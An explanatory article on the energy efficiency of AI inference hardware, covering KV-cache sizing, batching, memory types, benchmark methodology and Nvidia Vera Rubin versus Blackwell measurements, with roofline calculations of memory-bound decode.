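# The energy efficiency of AI chips and the case for specialised inference hardware

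## What an AI chip does when it answers a prompt

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Companies use accelerators for training and inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, the weights stay fixed while the model computes an answer to a prompt from a person or program.

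Large language models, which underlie chatbots and coding agents, have made inference expensive. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that this cost determines whether AI is economically viable. They add that, when they wrote, nobody had designed a GPU (the kind of chip Nvidia sells) or a TPU (Google's own accelerator) solely for language-model inference. Most language-model inference runs on general-purpose accelerators, which both train and run many kinds of model. Data centres also have limited electricity, so their operators care how much text a chip produces per unit of energy.

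### One prompt, step by step

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 140 GB of memory.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, units of text that average about 0.75 of an English word, according to the newsletter jamwithai. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through this model's 80 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's weights. Nearly all the work in both is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights.

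The first phase is prefill. The chip processes every token of the prompt in one pass, so for a 1,000-token prompt it reads each weight from memory once and uses it 1,000 times. Prefill ends when the chip produces the first token of the answer, so the longer prefill takes, the longer the user waits for the answer to begin.

During decode, which follows, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. For every token, it must read all the weights again and apply them to a single vector. In Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill does, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system.

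*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, works out how long it takes to read the weights of an example model from memory. The model has 200 billion weights, which occupy 400 GB at 16 bits each, or 12.5 GB per chip when split across 32 fourth-generation TPUs. Each chip reads its memory at about 1.23 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. If each pass yields one token, no user can receive more than about 100 tokens a second.

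Some models avoid part of this reading. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for any one token. All the weights must still stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

The weights are only part of what the chip reads. To compute attention for a new token, the model needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. These do not change, so the chip stores them in what engineers call the KV cache instead of computing them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one conversation at 16 bits:

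$$\text{KV cache in bytes} = 2 \times L \times h_{kv} \times d_{\text{head}} \times n \times 2$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *h*ₖᵥ the number of sets of keys and values in each layer, *d* the length of each key or value, and *n* the number of tokens so far. The first 2 counts the key and the value in each pair, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number. With 80 layers, eight sets and vectors of length 128, Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token. The cache takes up 1.3 GB after 4,096 tokens (some 3,000 words) and would take up 42.9 GB after 131,072, the length of a book. The chip rereads the whole cache for each new token, so long conversations slow down.

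Model designers have already worked to shrink the cache. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, kept separate keys and values for each of its many attention heads. At the longer length, it would need 618 GB of cache, more than the 350 GB its weights take up. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller.

### Batches, and why serving differs from training

A chip that serves one user reads 140 GB of weights to produce one token. Operators avoid this waste by serving many requests in a batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that this saving does not apply to the KV cache, because the chip still has to read a separate cache for each request.

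Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory. Llama 3 70B at 16 bits leaves 148 GB of that free, enough for the caches of about 110 conversations of 4,096 tokens, or three of 131,072. With 100 of the shorter conversations in a batch, the GPU reads 1.4 GB per token as that token's share of the weights, plus 1.3 GB for its conversation's cache. Doubling the batch would halve only the share of the weights, and the larger batch would not fit in memory.

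Answers also differ in length, which makes a fixed batch inefficient. In an example from *Continuous batching*, a GPU has room for three requests. Once two have finished, it works only on the third, and a fourth request has to wait until the third is complete. With continuous batching, the software admits a new request as soon as a place opens up.

Larger batches raise a chip's total output, but each step then involves more work, so every user's answer arrives more slowly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) lists both this delay and the extra memory as drawbacks of batching. Interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives, therefore falls as batches grow. Chatbot operators have to take this into account, while an operator who summarises documents overnight can ignore it.

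This conflict hardly arises in training. A run lasts for weeks and nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can put thousands of tokens through each weight matrix together. Training resembles prefill in this way, but adds a backward pass through the layers to work out how to change the weights. Training and decode both spread a large model over many chips, but training exchanges large blocks of data, so the capacity of the links matters most, while decode sends small messages often and is slowed by the delay on each. Because prefill and decode load a chip so differently, many operators run them on separate groups of chips, which is called disaggregated serving.

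### Types of chip

A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, can run any program, but that generality adds overhead. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's designers, pointed out that when a CPU multiplies matrices, it spends most of the energy on control logic and on fetching and storing the numbers, and little on the multiplications themselves.

A systolic array removes most of this overhead. It is a grid of units, 256 by 256 in Jouppi's example, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. The chip loads weights into the grid and feeds the input in from one edge. Each unit does its multiplication and passes the data directly to its neighbour, without going back to memory. The chip uses each number it fetches in more than 100 operations, and the energy overhead per operation falls by more than a factor of ten.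 This works well when many vectors pass through the same weights, as in prefill. In decode for a single user, the chip applies each weight it loads to only one vector, and the grid is idle most of the time.

GPUs began as graphics chips. Nvidia's contain a hundred or more programmable cores, and the same GPU can train a model, serve it, render images or run a scientific simulation. Since 2017 the cores have also included units for matrix multiplication, which were part of what made TPUs distinctive. A TPU devotes more of its design to large systolic arrays and is less flexible than a GPU. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), meaning a chip with a narrow purpose. "Custom chip" is a looser term for the accelerators that cloud companies and start-ups have designed for neural networks. Some of these, such as Groq's, are inference-specialised chips, designed mainly or only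 to run trained models.

The distinction between training and inference chips is loose in practice. Google started its first TPU project in late 2013, and that chip could only do inference. A year later, with the chip in fabrication, the team realised that a lack of training capacity was holding back new models, so it built the second TPU for training. Google then roughly alternated between the two purposes, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* (2022) describes the TPUv4i of 2020 as an inference unit, while Google sells the seventh generation, Ironwood, for both jobs. In April 2026 the company announced an eighth generation with separate chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, though Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run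 various workloads.

### Where the weights are kept

A chip can hold data in several kinds of memory, and none is large, fast and cheap at once. SRAM sits on the processor die, beside the arithmetic units. It is fast and uses little energy, but it takes up far more area per bit than DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor, with thousands of connections between them. Ordinary DRAM modules (DDR5 is the current standard) sit further away on the circuit board. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power.

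The table's capacities and bandwidths for HBM, DDR5 and flash are rough figures from Ma and Patterson. The SRAM capacities are for TPU 8t and 8i and come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The SRAM bandwidth is an estimate for the older TPU v5e from *How To Scale Your Model*.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on one TPU | 0.13 to 0.38 GB | about 18,000 GB/s | highest |
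| HBM4, one stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | high |
| DDR5, one module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | lower |
| Flash, one card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | lowest |

A single flash card could hold Llama 3 70B many times over, but reading the model once, as each token requires, would take 35 seconds. Eight stacks of HBM4 would take about 11 milliseconds. SRAM would be faster still, but holding the weights would take about 365 chips with 384 MB each, and the KV cache would need more. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it is unsuitable for the KV cache, which grows with every token.

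General-purpose accelerators therefore keep weights and cache in HBM and copy them piece by piece into SRAM for the arithmetic units to use. This makes the industry dependent on an expensive part. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026, but they expect HBM and DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run. The start-up Sail Research cites an estimate that HBM makes up more than 63% of the cost of producing an accelerator. Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, report that a shortage began in 2025 and will probably last at least until the end of 2027.

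### Number formats

The simplest way to read fewer bytes is to store each weight in fewer bits. Llama 3 70B takes 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4. Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that a larger model or batch then fits on the same chip, the same bandwidth delivers more weights per second, and many chips can do more operations per second on the smaller numbers. The TPU v5e, for example, has a peak of 197 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 394 trillion at 8, so a chip's advertised speed means little without the number format.

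Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values and a 4-bit format only 16. To limit the loss of precision, software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each. Patel and Singh report that one such method, GPTQ, reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. The intermediate results that pass between layers are harder to compress. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of these results are about 100 times larger than the rest, and simple rounding to 8 bits substantially reduces accuracy. Software has to treat these outliers separately, and the chip has to support the resulting mix of formats.

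### Watts and joules

Moving data also takes energy, which is measured in joules. Power is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip's power draw determines how many chips an operator can connect to a given power supply, while the joules it uses per token determine how much electricity an answer uses. A chip that draws twice the power of another but produces three times as many tokens per second is more efficient, even though it is harder to cool. Tokens per joule and tokens per second per watt are the same quantity.

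In Ma and Patterson's comparison, an HBM4 stack draws 40 watts to deliver 1,638 GB a second, or about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes around 49 picojoules, roughly ten times the few picojoules that Patel and Singh give for an arithmetic operation on an older manufacturing process. At that rate, reading all of Llama 3 70B for a single user takes about 3.4 joules per token. In the batch of 100 short conversations, reading the weights and cache takes about 0.07 joules per token. These figures are idealised and cover only memory, but the energy per token differs by a factor of 50 on the same hardware and model, depending on how the operator runs them.

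### The decision for a buyer or designer

A company with a large fleet of general-purpose accelerators can keep buying them, since they improve with each generation and it can move them between training and serving as demand changes. Or it can buy or design chips with less arithmetic capacity and more, faster or closer memory, in the hope of producing more tokens from the same power. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designer of such a chip has to guess what models will look like when the first chips arrive, often two to three years later. The company has to decide whether to move inference to specialised chips and, if so, which kind, when, and for how much of its fleet.

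## Measuring efficiency so that two chips can be compared

People who test AI chips measure output and energy in different ways. In 2026, published tests of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, put its gain over the previous one, GB300 NVL72, at between 2 and 30 times. Both systems are racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. GB300 uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and the slightly older GB200 uses the original Blackwell GPUs.

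Much of the spread in efficiency figures comes from testers' choices about what to count, where to measure power, how fast each user must receive text, which number format and software to use, and what work to give the system.

### What to count

The quickest way to measure efficiency is to take a chip's peak arithmetic operations per second from its data sheet and divide by its thermal design power (TDP), the maker's power rating for the chip. A chip reaches that peak only if data always arrives in time, which rarely happens in decode. For example, Blackwell Ultra is specified to match Blackwell in memory bandwidth and 8-bit arithmetic and to be 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. But when Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran models on both chips for *InferenceX v2*, Blackwell Ultra was up to 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits and only 1.1 times as fast at 4 bits, perhaps because its software was still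 immature.

Peak operations are also a misleading measure of the whole industry's capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The first estimate uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

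Tokens are closer to what an operator sells, but a tester can count either output tokens alone or input and output tokens together. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the second count is nine times the first. The gap is far wider for coding agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and rereads the growing record at each step. In one set of recorded sessions, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of that input was already in the KV cache and needed little processing, so counting it overstates the work the system did. Counting only output understates the work because it leaves out prefill.

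In disaggregated serving, some GPUs do only prefill, so anyone measuring efficiency must also choose whether to count their power. InferenceX, a benchmark described below, normally divides output tokens by the power of the decode GPUs alone. If half the GPUs in a system do prefill, this makes the system look twice as efficient as it would if all its GPUs were counted.

### Where to measure power

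A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is easy to look up, but the chip may draw less than that, especially when it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Measuring the chip's power under load avoids this problem but leaves out the server's CPUs, ordinary memory, network cards and fans. All-in utility power is the widest measure, covering all the power the data centre must draw from the grid for each chip, including networking and cooling.

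Measuring only the chip's own power favours a chip whose supporting equipment uses a lot of power. Suppose two chips produce tokens at the same rate, one drawing 1,000 watts and the other 800. The second looks 25% more efficient. But if the first needs 300 watts for other equipment and the second needs 600, the totals are 1,300 and 1,400 watts, and the first is more efficient.

All-in figures are usually estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates its figures using its own model of data centres and assumes the same cooling overhead for every liquid-cooled chip. Vera Rubin can be cooled with liquid at 45°C, so a building designed for it could run without chillers and use less power than SemiAnalysis assumes.

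Provisioned power, the capacity an operator reserves for a system, also differs from the power the system draws. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises power-management software that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same megawatt. This is possible only because systems seldom draw all the power reserved for them.

### Converting the units

Testers often report tokens per second per megawatt. Since a megawatt is a million joules per second,

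$$\text{joules per token} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{\text{tokens per second per megawatt}}$$

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin produces 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt when running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, at 300 tokens a second for each user. That is 0.096 tokens per joule, or about 10.4 joules per output token. A kilowatt-hour yields about 347,000 tokens.

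Converting throughput and power to joules per token helps to catch mistakes. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives Vera Rubin 800,000 tokens per second against GB200's 80,000 "at The Same 150MW". At 150 megawatts, Vera Rubin would use nearly 190 joules per token. The 150 was probably the speed in tokens per second per user, and the throughput was probably for one megawatt, which would make it 1.25 joules per token.

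### Speed, number format and software

Batching lets every system operate at a range of points, from serving many users slowly to serving a few quickly, so a fair test compares systems across the whole range or at the same speed per user. Patel and colleagues compared the GB200 rack with the B200, a server that holds eight Blackwell GPUs. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the server, but at 130 the rack had almost no advantage.

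Buyers also pay for speed: the same article reports that Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude models at about 2.5 times the normal speed and 6 to 12 times the price. A chip reaches its highest throughput when it serves each user slowly, and its maker may quote the largest gain from a speed that few customers use, so neither figure is enough on its own.

Speed per user also has two definitions. Standard interactivity runs from the first token of the answer to the last. End-to-end interactivity starts when the user sends the request, so it includes prefill and any queue:

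$$\text{end-to-end interactivity} = \frac{n}{T_{\text{first}} + n\,t}$$

Here *n* is the number of output tokens, *T* the wait for the first token and *t* the time for each token after that. An answer of 444 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 4.4 seconds to write. If the user first waits five seconds, the end-to-end speed is only 47 tokens a second. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that some of Nvidia's entries achieved high interactivity on the standard measure in exchange for long waits for the first token.

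Comparing chips that use different number formats mixes the effect of the chip with that of the format. Patel and colleagues measured up to 100 times the performance of Nvidia's older H100 on GB300 when the H100 ran at 8 bits and GB300 at 4, but up to 65 times when both ran at 8. Whether the 4-bit result should count depends on how good the answers remain. The same team checked accuracy with school-level maths problems, and the 8-bit runs scored very slightly higher than the 4-bit ones. However, current models find these problems so easy that the test may hide a larger loss. For one model, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) ranked Google's Ironwood first on cost at 8 bits, but put Nvidia's chips ahead of it at 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

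Speculative decoding, in which a smaller model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, can affect measured efficiency as much as the choice of chip does. DeepSeek R1 has a built-in version called multi-token prediction. In one test by Patel and colleagues, turning it on cut the cost of a million tokens from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents. If only one of two chips is tested with speculative decoding, the difference in their results will mostly reflect the technique rather than the hardware.

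Software also improves quickly, and at a different rate for each chip. AMD's MI355X GPU doubled its throughput on DeepSeek R1 at some settings between December 2025 and January 2026, while Nvidia's H200, whose software was already mature, did not improve in four months. Comparing an old result for one chip with a new result for another therefore favours the chip with the new result. A comparison can also be biased against a chip that has just come out, because programmers have barely started work on its software. Quilici and colleagues found the MI355X level with the B200 on one measure of performance per dollar until a software update in August 2026 put the B200 ahead.

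The model and the task can change a result just as much. According to NVIDIA, GB300 produces up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek R1 with short, fixed-length requests. In long coding sessions, the figure is up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and around 80 times with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The H200 has less memory, so it is poorly suited to a model of that size.

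### The main benchmarks

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark, reruns its tests as software changes and publishes curves of throughput against interactivity. Its best-known scenario sends the model 8,000 tokens, asks for 1,000 and stops after that single turn. The prompts are random data, and the testers turn off prefix caching, the reuse of KV cache when requests begin with the same text, so every prompt needs a full prefill. The results are easy to reproduce and show clearly how the chip and its basic software perform, but they leave out the effects of caching, long conversations and tool use. Patel and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on performance in real use.

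SemiAnalysis added AgentX in August 2026 to cover that missing part, and its *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes the test. Volunteers recorded 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Software removed the prompts and code, kept the length and timing of each request, and noted which stretches of text recurred. To test a system, a program replaces the removed text with synthetic text, warms up the cache and replays the sessions for an hour at each load.

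The synthetic text could make the guesses in speculative decoding unrealistically good or bad, so AgentX sets the share of accepted guesses to a value measured elsewhere. The replay also cannot test whether the model still solves the task, so SemiAnalysis has to check accuracy separately. All the sessions come from SemiAnalysis' own work with a single coding agent, and other kinds of agent may load a system differently.

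Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts agents instead of tokens. Its main result is the largest number of coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the slowest tier requires 20 tokens per second and a first token within ten seconds, and the fastest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within three seconds. Three-quarters of requests must meet the speed target, and 95% must meet the first-token deadline. The tester doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the exact maximum.

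The sessions come from real code repositories, run to as many as 200 turns, and are kept private so that vendors cannot tune for them. The power figure, in megawatts, covers only the GPU and its HBM, measured under load, and excludes CPUs, networking and cooling. In the first results, Nvidia had tuned its own B300 and GB300 systems. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD's MI355X itself, and warns that these two may have more room to improve.

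MLPerf, the industry's longest-running family of AI benchmarks, has the strictest rules on power. *MLPerf Power* (2024) sets out a common method for devices that draw anywhere from microwatts to megawatts, and MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, requires testers to measure physical power with an analyser where feasible. But few companies submit these measurements. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) counted 31 power results from only three systems in the round it covered.

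A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, sends coding and business tasks to a system through the kind of interface that customers use. It compares the model's tool calls with reference answers, and a separate test checks whether the model can still fix real software bugs. These checks make it harder for a vendor to gain speed by degrading the model. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a university-led alternative that times the whole system, including the time spent waiting for a CPU to run an agent's tools. It also covers chips other than GPUs, such as those from Cerebras and Tenstorrent.

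### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, published the first measurements of Vera Rubin. It ran DeepSeek R1 on Vera Rubin and GB200, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Both systems used 4-bit numbers, multi-token prediction and disaggregated serving. At about 150 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many output tokens per megawatt as GB200.

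The GB200 results in that comparison dated from 2025, so Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's figures for Vera Rubin with their own July 2026 results for GB200 and GB300. They first recalculated their results by dividing output tokens by the all-in power of all the GPUs, as CoreWeave had done. Vera Rubin's gain over GB300 was close to 2 times at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. It rose to about 4 times at 200, fell, and then rose to 5.4 times at 300.

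That last figure reflects GB300's limits more than Vera Rubin's strength. GB300 can barely reach 300 tokens per second per user, and its throughput falls sharply as it approaches that speed. Dividing Vera Rubin's 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt by 5.4 gives about 18,000 for GB300, or some 56 joules per token. At 350 tokens per second per user, only Vera Rubin can run the model, using 14 joules per token. The article's opening presents 5.4 as the advantage over GB200, but according to its own data GB200 cannot reach 300 tokens per second per user.

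The comparison is provisional. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, SemiAnalysis had not verified the measurements, and Vera Rubin's software was new. Ibarra and colleagues also think the test's older model and short conversations favour Blackwell, since Vera Rubin's faster memory should help most with very large models and long contexts.

Nvidia's later results show much larger gains in the same direction. In August it announced up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia took the measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. By November, Shan and colleagues listed Vera Rubin and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip among the systems on InferenceX.

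| Test | Compared with | Tokens per second per user | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, single turn | GB200, 2025 software | about 150 | 10× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1, single turn | GB300, July 2026 | up to 100 | near 2× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1, single turn | GB300, July 2026 | about 200 | about 4× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1, single turn | GB300, July 2026 | 300 | 5.4× per megawatt |
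| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300, August 2026 | 160 | up to 30× per megawatt |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | GB300, November 2026 | at least 50 | 11× per kilowatt |
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | GB300, November 2026 | none | up to 2× per GPU |

The training result comes from *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). In September, *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reported a similar lead of 95% in that round of inference tests but gave no power figure.

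NVIDIA (2026) published enough detail about its MLPerf Endpoints comparison to check the calculation. Vera Rubin served 1,024 simultaneous requests on 32 GPUs and produced 41,414 tokens per second using 100.89 kilowatts, or 2.4 joules per token. GB300 served 48 requests on 48 GPUs and produced 2,210 tokens per second using 60 kilowatts, or 27 joules per token. Vera Rubin's throughput was therefore 11 times higher per kilowatt and 28 times higher per GPU. The two ratios differ because the Vera Rubin system used much more power per GPU.

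The hardware itself differs by smaller multiples. Ibarra and colleagues put Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's and its 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic throughput at twice Blackwell's. Vera Rubin and Blackwell Ultra both have 288 GB of HBM. Batch size explains much of the remaining difference. In the MLPerf runs, GB300 handled one request per GPU and Vera Rubin handled 32, so Vera Rubin could share each reading of the weights among far more users.

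GB300 was also running at 56 tokens per second per user, faster than the 50 required, so a somewhat larger batch might have narrowed the gap. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin result. NVIDIA describes the power figures as "provisioned" in one place and "operating" in another.

For short exchanges at ordinary chat speeds, a buyer can plan on about twice as many tokens per megawatt. The gain in long coding sessions is probably several times larger. Nvidia's figures are for operating points where GB300 performs badly, so a buyer would have to test its own models at its own speeds to measure that gain.

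### Google's energy per prompt

Benchmarks load a system heavily for a limited time, while a real service also has quiet hours and spare machines. Google measured its own service in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues (2025). The median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules.

The measurement includes the accelerators, their servers' CPUs and memory, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises or others fail, and data-centre overhead such as cooling. It excludes training, the internet connection and the user's device. Accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of the total, CPUs and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and overhead 0.02.

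By this count, a chip-level measurement would leave out about 40% of the energy. An accelerator that did the same work with half the energy would cut the total by 29% if nothing else changed. The saving would be larger if the new chip were also faster, because each server would then handle more prompts.

The paper does not give the length of the median answer, so readers cannot convert its result into joules per token and compare it with a benchmark. A median also gives little information about the heaviest users, whose agents may work for hours on one request. Google's figure for May 2025 had fallen by a factor of 33 in the previous 12 months, mostly through changes to models and software, so it may be far from what a prompt uses now.

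## Finding out whether memory or arithmetic limits the work

A benchmark measures how many tokens a system produces, but not whether memory or arithmetic limited the output. Someone considering a chip with faster memory needs to know which it was, because faster memory speeds up only work that memory limits. A short calculation using two figures for the chip and two for the work gives a first answer.

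### The roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a piece of work is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per byte moved from memory. The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson devised, combines this with the chip's peak arithmetic speed *P* and its memory bandwidth *B*. In the form that Patel and Singh use, for work of intensity *I*,

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

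Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak at an intensity of *P*/*B*, then stays flat. Below that intensity the work is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly. Above it the work is compute-bound, and faster memory would make no difference.

NVIDIA lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second and its peak arithmetic rate as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The arithmetic rate applies only to models in which half the weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. For an ordinary model the peak is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the corner is at 412 operations per byte.

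A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at 8 bits. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs 140 billion operations. For a single user, reading the weights takes 14.6 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. The intensity is two operations per byte, and the chip runs at about 0.5% of its peak arithmetic rate.

With a batch of *b* users, the chip uses each weight it reads for *b* tokens, so the intensity rises to 2*b*. Reading and arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 206. Prefill is usually well past that point. A 1,000-token prompt needs 71 milliseconds of arithmetic for the same 14.6 milliseconds of reading. By this calculation, an operator with a few hundred simultaneous users per GPU would not benefit from faster memory.

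### What a batch cannot share

The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache, which the chip reads separately for each user. Llama 3 70B, with its cache also at 8 bits, needs 0.67 GB of cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The H200's 141 GB of memory can hold the weights and about 105 such conversations, half the number needed for balance.

| Users in the batch | Context per user | Read per step | Reading time | Arithmetic time |
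|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negligible | 70 GB | 14.6 ms | 0.07 ms |
| 206 | negligible | 70 GB | 14.6 ms | 14.6 ms |
| 105 | 4,096 tokens | 140 GB | 29.3 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 3 | 131,072 tokens | 134 GB | 28.0 ms | 0.7 ms |

More memory capacity would not bring the third row into balance. Reading one user's cache takes 0.14 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that user's next token takes 0.08 milliseconds, so each extra user adds more reading time than arithmetic time. For this model and chip, the two times are equal at a context of about 2,200 tokens. At longer contexts, decode is memory-bound at any batch size.

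This happens because attention has a fixed intensity. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, so the chip performs 16 operations for each byte of cache, however many users it serves. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical model of decode speed, gives 32 for the larger Llama 3 405B. Both figures are far below the H200's 412. As contexts grow, attention makes up more of the work, so the overall intensity moves closer to that of attention. With 32 users, Llama 3 70B falls from 59 operations per byte at about 1,000 tokens of context to 20 at 128,000.

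In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only part of the batch. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to eight of them, so the average expert receives 1/32 of the batch, or about six tokens with 206 users. Giving every expert 206 tokens would take about 6,600 users, which is possible only in a large installation.

*LIMINAL* puts DeepSeek V3 at about 8 operations per byte with 32 users and short contexts, compared with 59 for Llama 3 70B. The DeepSeek figure is somewhat low because the calculation counts every expert as read at each step, when 32 users would need only about two-thirds of them. The load on the experts is also uneven. In a batch of 64, the busiest expert receives about three times the average number of tokens, and the whole batch has to wait for it.

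### The same comparison in energy

A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so only the slower of the two determines how long a step takes. Energy is different, because the operator pays for both. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, estimate the energy of a step as

$$E = \sum_i N_i\, e_i + P_{\text{static}}\, T$$

Here *N* is the number of operations or bytes of each kind, *e* is the energy each one takes, *P* is the power the chip draws even when idle, and *T* is the duration of the step. A chip that waits for memory therefore also wastes energy on idle power.

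Their figures for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, come mostly from published measurements:

| Activity on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit matrix operation | 0.70 picojoules |
| Reading SRAM beside the arithmetic units | 1.6 picojoules per bit |
| Reading the L2 cache, a larger SRAM that the whole chip shares | 4.7 picojoules per bit |
| Sending data to another GPU | 8 picojoules per bit |
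| Reading HBM | 13.1 picojoules per bit |

Many articles still quote much older numbers. Patel and Singh, for instance, repeat Horowitz's estimate that fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or 20 to 41 per bit. The estimate is for chips made on a 45-nanometre process, which manufacturers introduced in the late 2000s, and is now only of historical interest.

Ma and Patterson's figures for HBM4 work out to about 3 picojoules per bit, but they cover only the memory stack. On the A100, the DRAM accounts for 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules per bit that an HBM read uses, and moving the data across the GPU uses the other 8.5. So even memory that used no energy would cut the energy of an HBM read on that chip by only about a third, unless it also shortened the path to the arithmetic units.

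Reading the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 70B once takes 14.7 joules at the A100's energy per bit, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 joules. In a batch of 100 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, reading the weights and cache takes 0.29 joules per token, still nearly three times the energy of the arithmetic. Even in an unlimited batch, reading the cache would take 0.14 joules per token. Memory therefore takes more energy than arithmetic, as well as more time, though the energy difference is modest in a large batch.

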